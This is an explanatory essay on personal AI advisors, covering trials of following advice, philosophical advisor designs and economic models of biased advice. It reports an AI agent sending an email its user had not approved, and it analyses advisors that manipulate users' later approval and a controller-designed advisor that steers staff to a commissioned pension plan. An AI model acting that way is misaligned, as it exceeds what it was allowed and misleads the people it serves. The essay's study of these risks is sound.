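# Personal AI advisors: whether they lead people to better choices, and what happens when their advice is not followed

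## What a personal AI advisor is, and the steps between advice and a better choice

A personal AI advisor is an AI system that recommends actions to one person about their own life, such as what to eat, whether to take a job, or how to answer an angry message from a sister. The person remains free to act otherwise. Some advisors have a single purpose, such as a coaching app for people with diabetes. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, which reply in ordinary language to whatever the user types, become advisors when someone asks them what to do. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, with 20% using them for medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness information and 10% for emotional support or advice. Users ask for life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, according to an unpublished document from its developer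 OpenAI that the news outlet Infobae describes in *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026). Anthropic, a rival developer, counted about 6% for its own chatbot, Claude.

The principal is the person the advisor is meant to serve, who decides whether to act on its advice. The controller is whoever sets the advisor's aims or the rewards for following its advice, such as the company that trains the model or an insurer that offers it to policyholders. One person can be both if she writes her own instructions for a model on her own computer. More often, the controller is a firm with its own interests, and the principal sees only the advice.

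An avatar is an advisor with a lasting persona, or one built to model and speak for the person it serves. A coach character that keeps the same name and manner from day to day is an avatar, and so is a model trained on ten years of someone's emails to answer as she would. The email-trained model is an advisor as long as it is talking to her, but once it replies to other people in her name, it is acting for her rather than advising her.

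### Advice, delegation, nudges and rules

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions on the user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. With such a system, the user makes her decision when she hands over the task, so whether she follows its recommendations is mostly no longer a question. The same software can both advise and act. Infobae reports that Kyle, a New York finance worker, gave an AI agent access to his email, calendar and credit card so that it could organise his dates. ChatGPT drafted his messages to women, which left him to decide whether to send them, but on one occasion it sent an email that he had not approved.

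A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that shifts what people tend to choose, without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers, most of whom won't notice. Advice, by contrast, is an explicit recommendation, and the person can ask for the reasons and reject them. An AI advisor often combines the two, for example by listing a recommended evening walk first and putting the alternatives in a menu, or by sending its reminder when the user gets home. A trial of such a product measures the combined effect of the advice and the nudges, and can't show which was responsible unless the researchers also test them separately.

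A rule with penalties changes the consequences of a choice. If an employer docks $50 a month from staff who fail to log their walks, a high rate of walking is little evidence that anyone found the recommendation convincing. An insurer's discount for walkers falls between advice and a penalty, because everyone can still refuse to walk but loses the discount by doing so.

### One suggestion, from the screen to the blood test

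Ruth, an invented example, is 58, works at a desk, and has blood sugar that is above normal but below the diabetic range. An advisor suggests that she walk for half an hour every evening. Even if walking regularly would lower her blood sugar, a lot still has to go right before it falls.

First, Ruth has to ask, or the advisor has to prompt her. An advisor that waits for questions will miss people who do not realise they have one. An advisor that speaks up without being asked can reach them, but it has to be right often enough that they do not switch it off. *Design Sketches* (2026), a Forethought research note on software to help people decide, raises this difficulty about its own proposals.

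The advice must then lead to a better result than her baseline behaviour, meaning what she would do without it. If Ruth already walks home from the station, a further walk may add little. If she was about to take up swimming and would have stuck with it, the suggestion could leave her worse off. So advice that is sound for most people with raised blood sugar can be useless to her, and the advisor can't tell without the relevant facts about her. Deployed systems do have this weakness. The OpenAI document that Infobae describes lists among ChatGPT's faults a tendency to start analysing and answering before it has enough context.

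Next, Ruth has to accept the suggestion. Deciding to do something other than what the advisor recommended is called an override, and it may be a mistake or a correction. If she has a bad knee that she never mentioned to the advisor, she is probably right to refuse. A count of overrides doesn't distinguish her refusal from that of someone who refused because it was raining.

Accepting advice to walk takes less effort than walking. Adherence is the share of recommendations that people carry out, or the share of people who carry them out. These two measures can give very different results. If 100 people are advised to walk every day for 30 days and each walks on 15 of them, adherence is 50% of recommendations. Measured by people, it is 100% if one walk counts as following the advice, and 0% if all 30 are required.

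Ruth also has to keep walking. The usual laboratory test of average blood sugar reflects roughly the past two or three months, so two weeks of walking in spring will hardly show in a test taken in autumn. Then her blood sugar has to improve, which may not happen even if she walks every evening, for example if she buys a pastry on the way home.

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps (she asks or is prompted, the advice beats her baseline, she accepts it, she carries it out, she keeps it up, the outcome improves) succeeds for four in five of the people who reach it. Then about 26 people in 100 (0.8^6) would have lower blood sugar because of the advisor. If the advice were better than baseline for everybody and the other steps stayed the same, the figure would rise to 33. A more knowledgeable model mainly improves that one step, so even a large gain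 in knowledge can improve health only modestly.

Adherence helps people only when the advice is better than what they would have done anyway. If the advice is worse, a more persuasive advisor does more harm because more people follow it.

### Three standards for "better"

So far "better" has meant lower blood sugar, which is a measured outcome. Someone picks a quantity, ideally before the advice is given, and checks whether it changed. Ruth's opinion of the advisor cannot affect the laboratory result, but whoever picks the quantity also decides what to leave out. For example, Ruth could lower her blood sugar by skipping meals until she felt faint, which would still count as better.

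Another standard is later endorsement, meaning whether Ruth, looking back with the facts in front of her, is glad she did it. Forethought takes this as its aim, while granting that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world. The standard respects that the life is hers. But it has to specify when she is asked, since she may resent the walks in February and be grateful for them in June. An advisor that talks to her every day for a year may also shape the judgement she uses to assess it. Satisfaction at the time of use is even weaker evidence. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but people can find information helpful without doing anything differently.

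The third standard is an ethical one that does not depend on what Ruth wants now or will want later. It might give weight to promises, other people's interests, or the law. Somebody has to choose this standard, and if the controller does, the principal may be steered according to values she does not share.

These can conflict even over a single evening walk. Suppose Ruth used to spend that half hour with a housebound neighbour, whom she had promised to visit, and she drops the visits to walk. Six months later her blood sugar is down and she is delighted. The advice succeeded by the measured outcome and by her own endorsement, but it may well have failed by an ethical standard that gives weight to promises. If Ruth instead came to feel that she had traded the best part of her day for a number on a laboratory report, her blood sugar would be just as low, but she would no longer endorse the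 choice.

Measured outcomes are still worth studying, and they are what most trials can collect. But a researcher who has measured blood sugar still doesn't know whether Ruth is glad, or whether she did right by her neighbour.

### Comparing everyone offered the advice

Suppose that 100 people like Ruth receive the suggestion and 75 take it up. Comparing the 75 with the other 25 is a misleading test of the advice, because people chose whether to follow it. Those who started walking may have been healthier or less busy to begin with, or they may have already resolved to change, in which case many of them will also have cut down on sweet drinks that month. If that resolve explained all of the improvement, the 75 would still do better than the 25, and the advisor would wrongly get the credit.

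A large trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, shows how misleading it can be to compare people who followed advice with people who did not. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, people who said they had followed the personal advice showed a larger improvement in well-being than people who said they had not, by 0.11 on the researchers' combined score. In the control group, people who said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions about hobbies were also ahead of those who had not, by 0.17. But the difference between the whole advice group and the whole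 control group was −0.02, with a range of uncertainty that included zero. Luettgau and colleagues warn that people who were ready to change could have been more likely both to follow the advice and to improve.

An intention-to-treat comparison is the standard way to avoid this problem. Researchers randomly choose who is offered the advice, then compare everyone offered it with everyone not offered it, whether or not they followed it. Resolute people and busy people end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, so a final difference larger than chance would produce comes from the offer. The method needs final measurements from nearly everyone, because if the people who gave up walking also skip the last blood test, the people measured are again partly self-selected. In the GPT-4o trial, about 95% of participants returned, at similar rates across the groups, so this is less of a concern.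 But the control group also talked to a chatbot, so the near-zero difference means that personal advice did no better than a chat about hobbies. The trial does not show how either compares with no conversation.

The method measures the average effect of offering people the advisor, including those who don't follow its advice. This is usually the right number for a health service deciding whether to provide an advisor, because some of its patients won't follow the advice either. Ruth may instead want to know how much she would gain if she actually walked.

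Under two assumptions the one figure can be turned into the other. Let the average gain over all 100 people offered the advice, measured against the comparison group, be 3 points on a health score where higher is better. That is 300 points in total. If the offer does nothing for the 25 who ignore it, and nobody in the comparison group takes the same action, all 300 points belong to the 75 who followed:

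gain per follower = average gain ÷ share who follow = 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4 points

Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect.

The assumption that the suggestion had no effect on the 25 who didn't follow it fails if the suggestion changes something other than walking. Someone who hates walking might be frightened by the suggestion and give up sugary drinks instead. If each of the 25 gained 1 point this way, the followers would account for only 275 of the 300 points, or about 3.7 each. Reminders could also harm people who ignore them, by making them feel that they have failed. If each of the 25 lost 1 point, the followers must have gained 325 points in total, or about 4.3 each.

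The assumption about the comparison group is the more fragile of the two, since people already know they can go for a walk. Suppose that 35 in every 100 people in that group walk daily without an advisor. The offer then added 40 walkers, not 75, and if it made no difference to those who would have walked anyway, all 300 points come from those 40. That is 7.5 points each, nearly twice the first answer. This figure applies only to people who walk because of the offer, and they may differ from those who walk unprompted. It also assumes that nobody stopped walking because a machine told them to walk, though some people do react that way.

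The calculation does not work for the GPT-4o trial, because the control group received advice about hobbies. In the advice group, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. This gap of 16 percentage points is not the share of people who took a particular action because of the offer, so dividing by it would give a meaningless result.

Those percentages are also self-reported adherence, or what people say they did. Luettgau and colleagues note that their participants may have misremembered, or given the answer that seemed expected of them. Observed adherence comes from a record, such as a phone's step count or a pharmacy's refill log. Records can have gaps (a phone left on the desk counts no steps), but they aren't distorted by a wish to give the expected answer. If 75 people say they walked and only 50 did, and the two assumptions otherwise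 hold, the gain per follower is 300 ÷ 50, or 6 points, and the published answer of 4 is too low. The intention-to-treat figure is still 3, because calculating it doesn't require knowing who walked. But when the outcome is measured by a questionnaire rather than a blood test, as well-being was in the GPT-4o trial, a wish to give the expected answer can distort the outcome too. If that wish is stronger in one group than the other, it also distorts the intention-to-treat figure.

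## Arguments over how far an advisor should steer

Ruth's advisor told her to walk. Another might have asked what she hoped to change and let her come up with walking on her own, or spoken up only when she was about to order a second pudding. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which of these an advisor should do. The choice also affects what a trial can measure, because there is no adherence to measure when an advisor recommends nothing.

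### A judge that applies the user's own values

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) start with someone who cares about the environment but throws an empty cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the bin's contents end up. Her values are fine, but she lacks time and facts. They propose software that would take her moral criteria as input, gather the relevant facts and name the option that best meets the criteria, perhaps with the others ranked below it. A user with no moral theory could answer questions about what she thinks is right in various situations, and the software would work out rules from her answers.

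The artificial moral advisor is modeled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", who knows every non-moral fact, can use all of them at once, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion about it and judges consistently. Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict, but the artificial advisor tells a user only what she ought to do given her own principles. A panel of moral experts would limit this by setting filters that stop the software from advising on, say, killing or stealing.

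Some of the advice will strike users as wrong. An advisor might tell a utilitarian, who believes in doing the most good overall, to give away half her income. She could decide to give a third instead, or reject utilitarianism as too demanding. Giubilini and Savulescu count this conflict as a benefit because it makes her adjust her principles and judgements until they fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

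Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that the design relies on a stable set of values, which people don't have. A person's priorities shift with recent experience, the wording of the question and the options in front of her. They argue that she could never enter her "true" values, because she is never free of bias. They also think these shifts are useful, because people have to respond to situations that nobody foresaw.

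A filter with a rule against racial discrimination could also block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses. Giubilini and Savulescu reply to such worries that exceptions will be rare, but they have in mind cases where killing or stealing is justified. Liu and colleagues point out that values conflict every day, and they seem right about the advice people usually want. For example, taking a job abroad while a parent is ill breaks no basic rule but still involves conflicting values.

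### A questioner that withholds the verdict

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argue that the artificial moral advisor leaves its user too little to do. Once she has chosen her values, she only decides whether to take the advice. She needn't understand how the advice follows from her values, so if the software stopped working, she might choose no better than before. Nothing prompts her to question her values either, and she may be even less inclined to question them once a reliable machine bases its advice on them.

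In their alternative, the user first proposes her own answer, and the assistant tests it. It checks whether the answer depends on a false factual claim, whether a key word has more than one meaning, whether the conclusion follows, and whether she knows how far it departs from common opinion. The assistant can also point out that she is short of sleep or hasn't eaten. It gives practical advice only after she has decided, and only on how to carry out her decision. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, adds that AI could improve people morally more than human teaching does only if it aims at their capacity to decide rather than directly at their behaviour.

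Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, defend the Socratic design with an example about the weather. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point out of the window. Either way she learns that it is raining, but when he points, she can see it for herself and doesn't have to rely on his word. Landes and colleagues want moral advisors to help people see for themselves why an act is wrong, because someone who understands the reasons can deal with a new case, while someone who has only been told that the act is wrong may not be able to.

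An advisor can still steer people when it withholds a verdict. Landes and colleagues note that a question such as "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can work as an instruction. The assistant's developers also decide which claims it challenges. Lara and Deckers say the assistant would need algorithms to keep it from favouring any set of values, which is a demanding requirement. They also expect it to be more persuasive than a human discussion partner, partly because people come to trust machines with a good record and software can adapt its manner to the user's personality. Such an assistant could influence people strongly by asking questions.

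Lara and Deckers admit that better reasoning may not change behaviour, because strong emotion or a weak will can keep people from acting on their conclusions. They hope that good arguments, and virtual reality that makes consequences vivid, will indirectly change people's feelings.

### Guardian angels and a draft rule for chatbots

The "guardian angel" that Forethought sketches runs on top of the user's email, chat and phone and, without being asked, looks for signs that she is about to do something she will regret. Some of its detectors look for legal, financial or personal risks. Others look for a "hot state", meaning that she is tired, rushed or upset. Depending on how serious the problem seems, the software may do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning with its reasons. It can also optionally alert someone she trusts.

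Forethought's "reflection scaffolding" is closer to the Socratic assistant. It is a coach that lets the user do most of the talking, asks about what it has noticed, and helps her separate what she wants from what she thinks she ought to want. Unlike Lara and Deckers, Forethought includes small experiments and later check-ins to see how they went.

Forethought contrasts these guardian angels with "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. Both could use the same technology. Software that recognises when a user is upset can suggest that she wait until morning, or it can use that moment to sell her something. Forethought accepts that users would therefore need a lot of trust in whoever runs the software. It also worries that people will find guardian angels paternalistic, and suggests describing their job as "catching silly mistakes". That description might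 help with sales, but it wouldn't make the software any less paternalistic.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft text for the document in which a company sets out how its model should behave. It describes the AI as a caring advisor, "not a decision-maker". Unlike the Socratic assistant, this advisor gives a recommendation if the user wants one and it has enough context. When the stakes are high, it should ask whether the user should decide so quickly, or alone. It may raise an ethical point the user has missed, as long as it says that the point is separate from their question. If the user disagrees, the AI should still help them, unless that would break its rules against causing harm.

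The draft compares the answers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to four questions with the answers its researcher had hoped for. When the head of an AI company asked whether to pause development over safety worries, he rated the answers "fairly bad". The models analysed the strategy at length but rarely questioned how the executive was making the decision or mentioned his or her likely biases. An executive dividing computing power between teams also got too much opinion and detail, and too few questions. When a senator's aide asked which health bills to prioritise, a couple of models mentioned the public benefit of a pandemic bill, but only in passing. The researcher found the answers to a product manager who wanted to change careers acceptable, but he wanted the models to explore why she was restless.

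He calls his conclusions very tentative. He spent a couple of days on the work and judged the answers by his own idea of a good one. Three of the four questions came from people with unusual power, so the exercise is weak evidence about advice to someone like Ruth. Still, his main complaint, that models start analysing before they know enough, matches a fault in ChatGPT that OpenAI lists in its own document.

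Under the draft, the AI should hold back an ethical point if the user would find it preachy. This looks likely to backfire, because the people least interested in how their choices affect others would hear least about those effects. The draft also still allows a good deal of steering. In the computing example, the model answer leans towards more resources for the team working on AI safety, and states that this rests partly on a view about what is good for society. Knowing this, the executive can discount the advice, but it still reflects a view that someone else chose.

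### An angry resignation letter

In another invented example, Daniel has just learned that his manager gave his project to a colleague. Late at night, he writes a letter resigning immediately, with two paragraphs accusing his manager of dishonesty. He has two children and enough savings for one month.

Suppose he has told an artificial moral advisor that he values honesty and providing for his children, and he asks it whether to send the letter. It checks his notice period, his savings and the local job market, then ranks "find another job, then resign frankly" first and sending the letter tonight last. But if he had ranked honesty far above everything else, the advisor, working as designed, might put sending it tonight first.

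The Socratic assistant would first ask Daniel for his own view. He says that she betrayed him and that he should resign. The assistant then asks what he means by "betrayed", whether he knows that the decision was hers, and whether he is aware that he slept four hours last night. Daniel may realise that her boss could have made the decision. Or he may answer every question and still want to resign, in which case the assistant helps him do it properly.

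Both of those designs depend on Daniel asking for help, which angry people often don't do. The guardian angel would notice the letter's tone, the recipient and the time, and offer to hold the message until nine the next morning or suggest a calmer version. Forethought proposes a similar "heated-email guard" as a first product. The guard can work without judging whether Daniel should leave his job, and he can still press send. If he opened a chatbot that followed Forethought's draft text, it would question whether he needed to act so quickly, suggest options between staying and quitting in anger, and give its opinion if he asked.

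The delay looks like the best help available with the letter, because waiting a night would do Daniel almost no harm and he can't take the letter back once his manager has read it. For the larger decision about whether to leave, a delay only gives him time to think, and he may want a recommendation or some hard questions.

The designs also need different tests. A researcher could record whether Daniel chose the moral advisor's top option, or whether he accepted the guardian angel's delay. The Socratic assistant makes no recommendation, so the researcher would have to find out whether he reasons better, perhaps by taking the assistant away after six months and seeing how he handles the next quarrel. Landes and colleagues have this situation in mind when they object that users of a directive advisor will be no better off morally once they can no longer consult it.

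### Reliance, and values entered in error

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. Landes and colleagues compare it to how people who constantly use GPS lose their sense of direction. They think the moral loss would be worse, since moral skill is part of being human and map-reading is only useful. But evidence about navigation doesn't show that people who take moral advice from software become worse at judging for themselves.

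Liu, Vallor and their colleagues share the worry but add that users can reject advice, ignore it or get a second opinion. Giubilini and Savulescu would say that surprising advice makes people think harder. Lara and Deckers counter with an earlier proposal for a similar advisor, in which Savulescu and Hannah Maslen conceded that the advisor might encourage people to defer to it rather than think more deeply.

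How much this matters probably depends on how often a decision comes up. Daniel will resign from a job only a few times in his life, so he has little practice to lose. But he disagrees with colleagues every week, and if he handed all of those disagreements to an advisor, he could lose a skill he needs. The Socratic design protects that skill, but Landes and colleagues acknowledge that moral thinking is tiring and that people find it uncomfortable or even infuriating to face their own inconsistencies. If that leads Daniel to stop using the assistant, it won't teach him anything.

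An advisor that follows a person's stated values will also follow the mistaken ones. Daniel, for example, may have put honesty first in the week after a friend lied to him. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that the software could suggest other values, or tell him what people he admires did in similar situations. That would help, but it would also give whoever writes the suggestions more influence over him.

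The argument of Liu and colleagues also applies to Forethought's aim of later endorsement. That aim seems to avoid the problem because Daniel's judgement next month can correct what he wants tonight. But as with Ruth's walks, his answer would depend on when someone asked him, and it isn't obvious that his mood next month would reflect what he really wants better than his anger does tonight. In its sketch of a better content feed, Forethought suggests combining what users are drawn to, how they rate it a few days later, and what they say in occasional longer interviews. In Daniel's case, this would at least prevent one bad day from determining the advice.

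### Endorsement that the advisor produced

An advisor can earn Daniel's later approval either by giving him advice that turns out well or by changing what he thinks of the result. If, every evening after he resigns, the advisor reminds him how badly his manager behaved and praises his courage, he may be glad he left even if leaving was a mistake. A developer who trained the advisor to maximise later approval would reward both methods equally, even if no one intended any manipulation.

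Under the draft text, the AI should raise considerations openly, which rules out some of the worst methods of steering. But whether it should challenge a user's view of a decision depends on whether she would thank it now or in hindsight, and the AI may have shaped her later view. The Socratic assistant has a similar problem. Lara and Deckers expect users to feel prouder of decisions they reach themselves, but that pride could make users more likely to endorse bad decisions as well as good ones.

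Giubilini and Savulescu concede that users would judge the moral advisor's answers by the same criteria it used to produce them. They reply that it will sometimes give an answer the user finds hard to accept, which forces her to reconsider. Training an advisor to win approval would discourage it from giving such answers.

A randomised comparison could show that people's endorsement of their own choices is sometimes weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Researchers could take 200 people in Daniel's position and give half an advisor that urges them to stay and half one that urges them to go. If 80% of each group are happy with their choice a year later, their endorsement can't show which advice was better. Perhaps both choices were fine, or perhaps people came to like whatever they had done. To find out more, the researchers would need measures that the advisor can't easily influence,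 such as income or sick days. They could also ask people, before any advice, what they would count as a bad result.

### Eight tools and one user

*AI for life strategy advice* describes a 2026 self-experiment. The writer, who has a PhD in philosophy, gave eight tools a short account of his circumstances and five life goals, and asked them to improve the goals themselves. He scored each tool from −5 to +5 on whether it seemed to offer real insight.

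| Tool | Score | What he reported |
|---|---|---|
| Auren, a commercial life coach | −2 | Quickly told him he was spread too thin, with little justification |
| Sybil, a commercial spiritual guide | 0 | Praised his goals and offered no criticism |
| Wisethinking, a commercial philosophy tool | 1 | Asked good questions but kept to his framing |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 0 | Gave a thorough audit with nothing new to him |
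| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | Asked some searching questions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to be a teacher of wisdom | 2 | Suggested goals he had left out |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the "Aiden Cinnamon Tea" instructions | −2 | Told him his goals were a defence against grief |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same instructions | 4 | Noticed a pattern in his life that he had never put into words |

The low score for Sonnet 4.5 is the most useful result for the argument about endorsement. The Aiden instructions, which stand in for a chatbot that closed in January 2026, are meant to move users away from treating life as something to optimise. Under these instructions, Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed hidden grief and rage from a page of goals. Any objection from the writer could be taken as further proof of defensiveness, so he had no way to show that the advice was wrong. He found it presumptuous, but a user who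 accepted it might have called it insight and given it a 4.

The scores can't show how the tools would rank for anyone else, because one person marked the answers, knew which tool had produced each, and cared more about new ways of seeing his goals than about help in reaching them. Someone with settled goals might rank many of the tools in the opposite order. The top score would also be hard to repeat, because it came from a conversation in which Sonnet 4.6 first refused the instructions, then agreed to play the character, and later gradually returned to its usual style.

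The writer concludes that progress in general models will matter more than product design, since the commercial tools did worse than well-prompted Claude. His results only partly support this. GPT-5.3 scored 0, and the version that reasons at length before answering, which he tried later, scored 3. But Claude Opus 4.6, which a commenter had described as far smarter than the models he tested, scored only 1, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 1, 2 and 4 depending on its instructions. He ran each test only once, so some of these differences could be due to luck.

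## Formal models of following advice, paying for it, and following it only in part

Suppose Ruth's insurer runs the advisor that tells her to walk, and she knows the insurer would like her to walk a little more than is best for her. Since the 1980s, economists have modeled how much she can still learn from such advice and when she should follow it. Researchers in operations management, who study planning in firms and hospitals, start instead from the fact that people follow only some of the advice they get. Both kinds of model derive results from assumptions, so they can show what is possible but not how common it is.

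### Conflicting interests make advice vaguer

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message itself has no direct effect on either one's payoff, and the sender is free to lie. Crawford and Sobel prove that the sender will in effect report only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better when the two have more similar interests.

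For example, suppose Ruth's best daily walk could be any length from 0 to 60 minutes, and she considers each equally likely. The advisor has worked out the right number, and the insurer would like her to walk 6 minutes more than that. If Ruth believed whatever figure she saw, the insurer would have the advisor add 6. She would realize this and subtract 6, so the insurer would have the advisor add 12, and she would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

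Two vague messages can still work. "Take a short walk" means the right number is below 18, and "take a long walk" means it is above 18. Ruth walks for the middle of the range she is given, which is either 9 or 39 minutes. If the right number is exactly 18, the insurer would like her to walk for 24 minutes, which is 15 minutes away from both responses. The insurer therefore prefers the short walk when the right number is below 18 and the long walk when it is above 18, so it has no reason to lie.

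If the insurer wants only 3 extra minutes, the advisor can send three distinct messages that are informative, with boundaries at 8 and 28 minutes. If it wants 15 or more, Ruth can learn nothing from the messages and does best to walk for 30 minutes whatever the advisor suggests. (These figures assume that each side's loss is the square of the difference between how long Ruth walks and how long that side wants her to walk.) A precise figure from a biased advisor is therefore less informative than it looks. If the insurer wants 6 extra minutes and Ruth's screen shows "37 minutes", she should take it to mean "more than 18".

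Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such patterns of messages exist. They supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

### The obedience condition

A controller can do better if it commits to a rule for giving advice before it knows anything about the person. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses a rule for producing the information and cannot distort or hide the result. The receiver knows the rule and correctly interprets whatever she hears.

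They show that the sender loses nothing by sending only recommendations, such as "choose B", that the receiver always follows. She will follow them only if the sender's rule for making recommendations meets the obedience condition, which requires that she always expect to do at least as well by following the recommendation she receives as by doing anything else. Checking this for "choose B" against an alternative A involves multiplying three numbers for each situation she might be in: how likely the situation is, how often the rule recommends B in it, and how much better B is than A in it (a negative number if B is worse). The condition holds against A if these products add up to zero or more. Bergemann and Morris group this work with earlier research on communication in games under the heading "information design".

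A hypothetical example shows how much a controller can gain from this. An employer offers staff two pension plans, A and B, and an AI advisor to help them choose. B is right for 30% of the staff and A for the other 70%. A right choice is worth 1 to the person and a wrong one 0. The advisor can tell which plan is right for each person, but the staff can't. The pension provider controls the advisor and earns a commission on B, so it wants everyone to choose B. The staff know all of this, including the rule the advisor follows.

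An honest advisor would recommend the right plan to each person. All 100 people would choose correctly, for an average value of 1.0, and 30 of them would choose B. With no advisor, everyone would choose A and 70 would be right, for an average of 0.70. The provider would gain nothing by recommending B to everyone, because the recommendation would carry no information and people would still choose A.

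Instead, the advisor can recommend B to the 30 people for whom it is right and to x of the other 70. Someone who hears "choose B" then knows that B is right for her with probability 30 ÷ (30 + x). She will follow the recommendation if this probability is at least one half, so x can be as high as 30. With x at 30, the advisor recommends B to 60 people, half of them wrongly, and A to the remaining 40. Those 40 have no reason to doubt the advice, because the advisor recommends A only when A is right.

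So 60% of the staff choose B, although all of them know that A is right for 70%. In total, 30 + 40 = 70 people choose correctly, the same number as without an advisor. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same numbers for a prosecutor who designs an investigation so that a judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

The calculation assumes that indifferent people follow the advisor's recommendation. This matters little, since the provider could recommend B to 29 of the others instead of 30 and give everyone a small reason to comply. The calculation also assumes that the provider commits to its rule, which matters more. If the provider could choose what to tell each person after learning which plan was right for her, it would always recommend B, and everyone would ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow think commitment is realistic where, for example, the law requires disclosure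 or a rating agency has a fixed scoring procedure. It is also fairly realistic for a deployed AI advisor, at least until the controller changes the model, because outsiders can test the advisor on hundreds of invented employees.

Most users won't see the results of such tests, though. If the staff wrongly believed the advisor was honest, the provider could recommend B to everyone. All 100 would then choose B, and only 30 would be right. So the guarantee that advice won't leave people below 0.70 depends on whether they know how the advisor works.

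### Adding a reward for the controller's option

Kamenica's (2019) review of this literature distinguishes influencing people through information from influencing them through incentives such as payments. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model leaves out payments, but we can easily add one to the pension example by having the provider pay a bonus, worth r to the person, to anyone who chooses B.

Someone who hears "choose B" now compares two amounts. B is worth 30 ÷ (30 + x) plus the bonus r, and A is worth x ÷ (30 + x). Multiplying both by 30 + x gives the condition for her to follow:

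30 + r(30 + x) ≥ x

The largest x that satisfies this is 30(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r). Adding the 30 people for whom B is right gives the total number who choose B:

number choosing B = 60 ÷ (1 − r)

With no bonus, 60 people get B, as before. A bonus of 0.2 raises this to 75, and B is right for 30 of them and wrong for 45. The other 25 correctly get A, so 55 people choose the right plan. With a bonus of 0.4, all 100 get B, which is right for only 30.

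| Advisor | Choose B | Follow the advice | Right choices | Average bonus | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no bonus | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Provider's rule, no bonus | 60% | 100% | 70% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Provider's rule, bonus of 0.2 | 75% | 100% | 55% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Provider's rule, bonus of 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The average total stays at 0.70 because the provider always makes the advice just good enough that people are indifferent between following it and choosing A. A larger bonus lets the provider give worse advice, and the loss from the worse advice exactly cancels the increase in the bonus. If the bonus were above 0.4, people would choose B without any advice, and more money would only make them better off, so the provider has no reason to pay more.

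Adherence is 100% in every row of the table, while the share of right choices ranges from 100% to 30%. A researcher who recorded only whether people followed the advice could not tell the honest advisor from the worst one. Asking people whether they were satisfied with the deal would not help either, because those with the bonus of 0.4 are on average exactly as well off as those with none.

Whether the bonus is profitable for the provider depends on how much it earns each time an employee chooses B. If it earns v, measured in the same units, its profit per employee is 0.6(v − r) ÷ (1 − r). This profit rises with r when v is more than 1 and falls when v is less than 1. So the provider will pay for adherence only if a sale is worth more to it than the right pension is worth to the employee. In that case it will raise r to 0.4, and the employees will get none of the gain.

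The provider could instead pay for following the advice, whichever plan the advisor recommends. With a payment of 0.2, someone who hears "choose B" faces the same choice as before, so 75 people still choose B and 55 are still right. But the 25 who hear "choose A" now also collect 0.2, which raises the average total to 0.75. Staff would be slightly better off, although the advice would be just as bad.

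A bonus for B also brings the interests of the staff closer to those of the provider, but makes the advice less informative. With a bonus of 0.4, the advice contains no information. This is the opposite of Sobel and Crawford's result, and Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that it can happen in their model. Similar interests make Ruth more willing to believe what she hears in the walking example, but people in the pension example already know how far to believe the advisor, and the bonus only lowers the amount of evidence they need before they choose B.

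These results assume that employees weigh the bonus correctly against the pension. The bonus arrives next month, but employees may not notice a poor pension for 30 years. Someone who gives the bonus too much weight will accept even worse advice and end up below 0.70.

### A plan that someone follows only in part

Everyone in the pension example follows every recommendation. Real users often don't: in one field experiment, merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. They ask what an advisor should recommend if it expects this. In their model, a person in a given situation takes the recommended action with probability θ, and otherwise does what she usually does:

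actual behaviour = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × baseline

The adherence level, θ (theta), ranges from 0, where the person never takes the advice, to 1, where she always does. The model is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of linked decisions. Each action brings some reward and leads to a new situation, which may depend partly on chance. Later rewards count for less.

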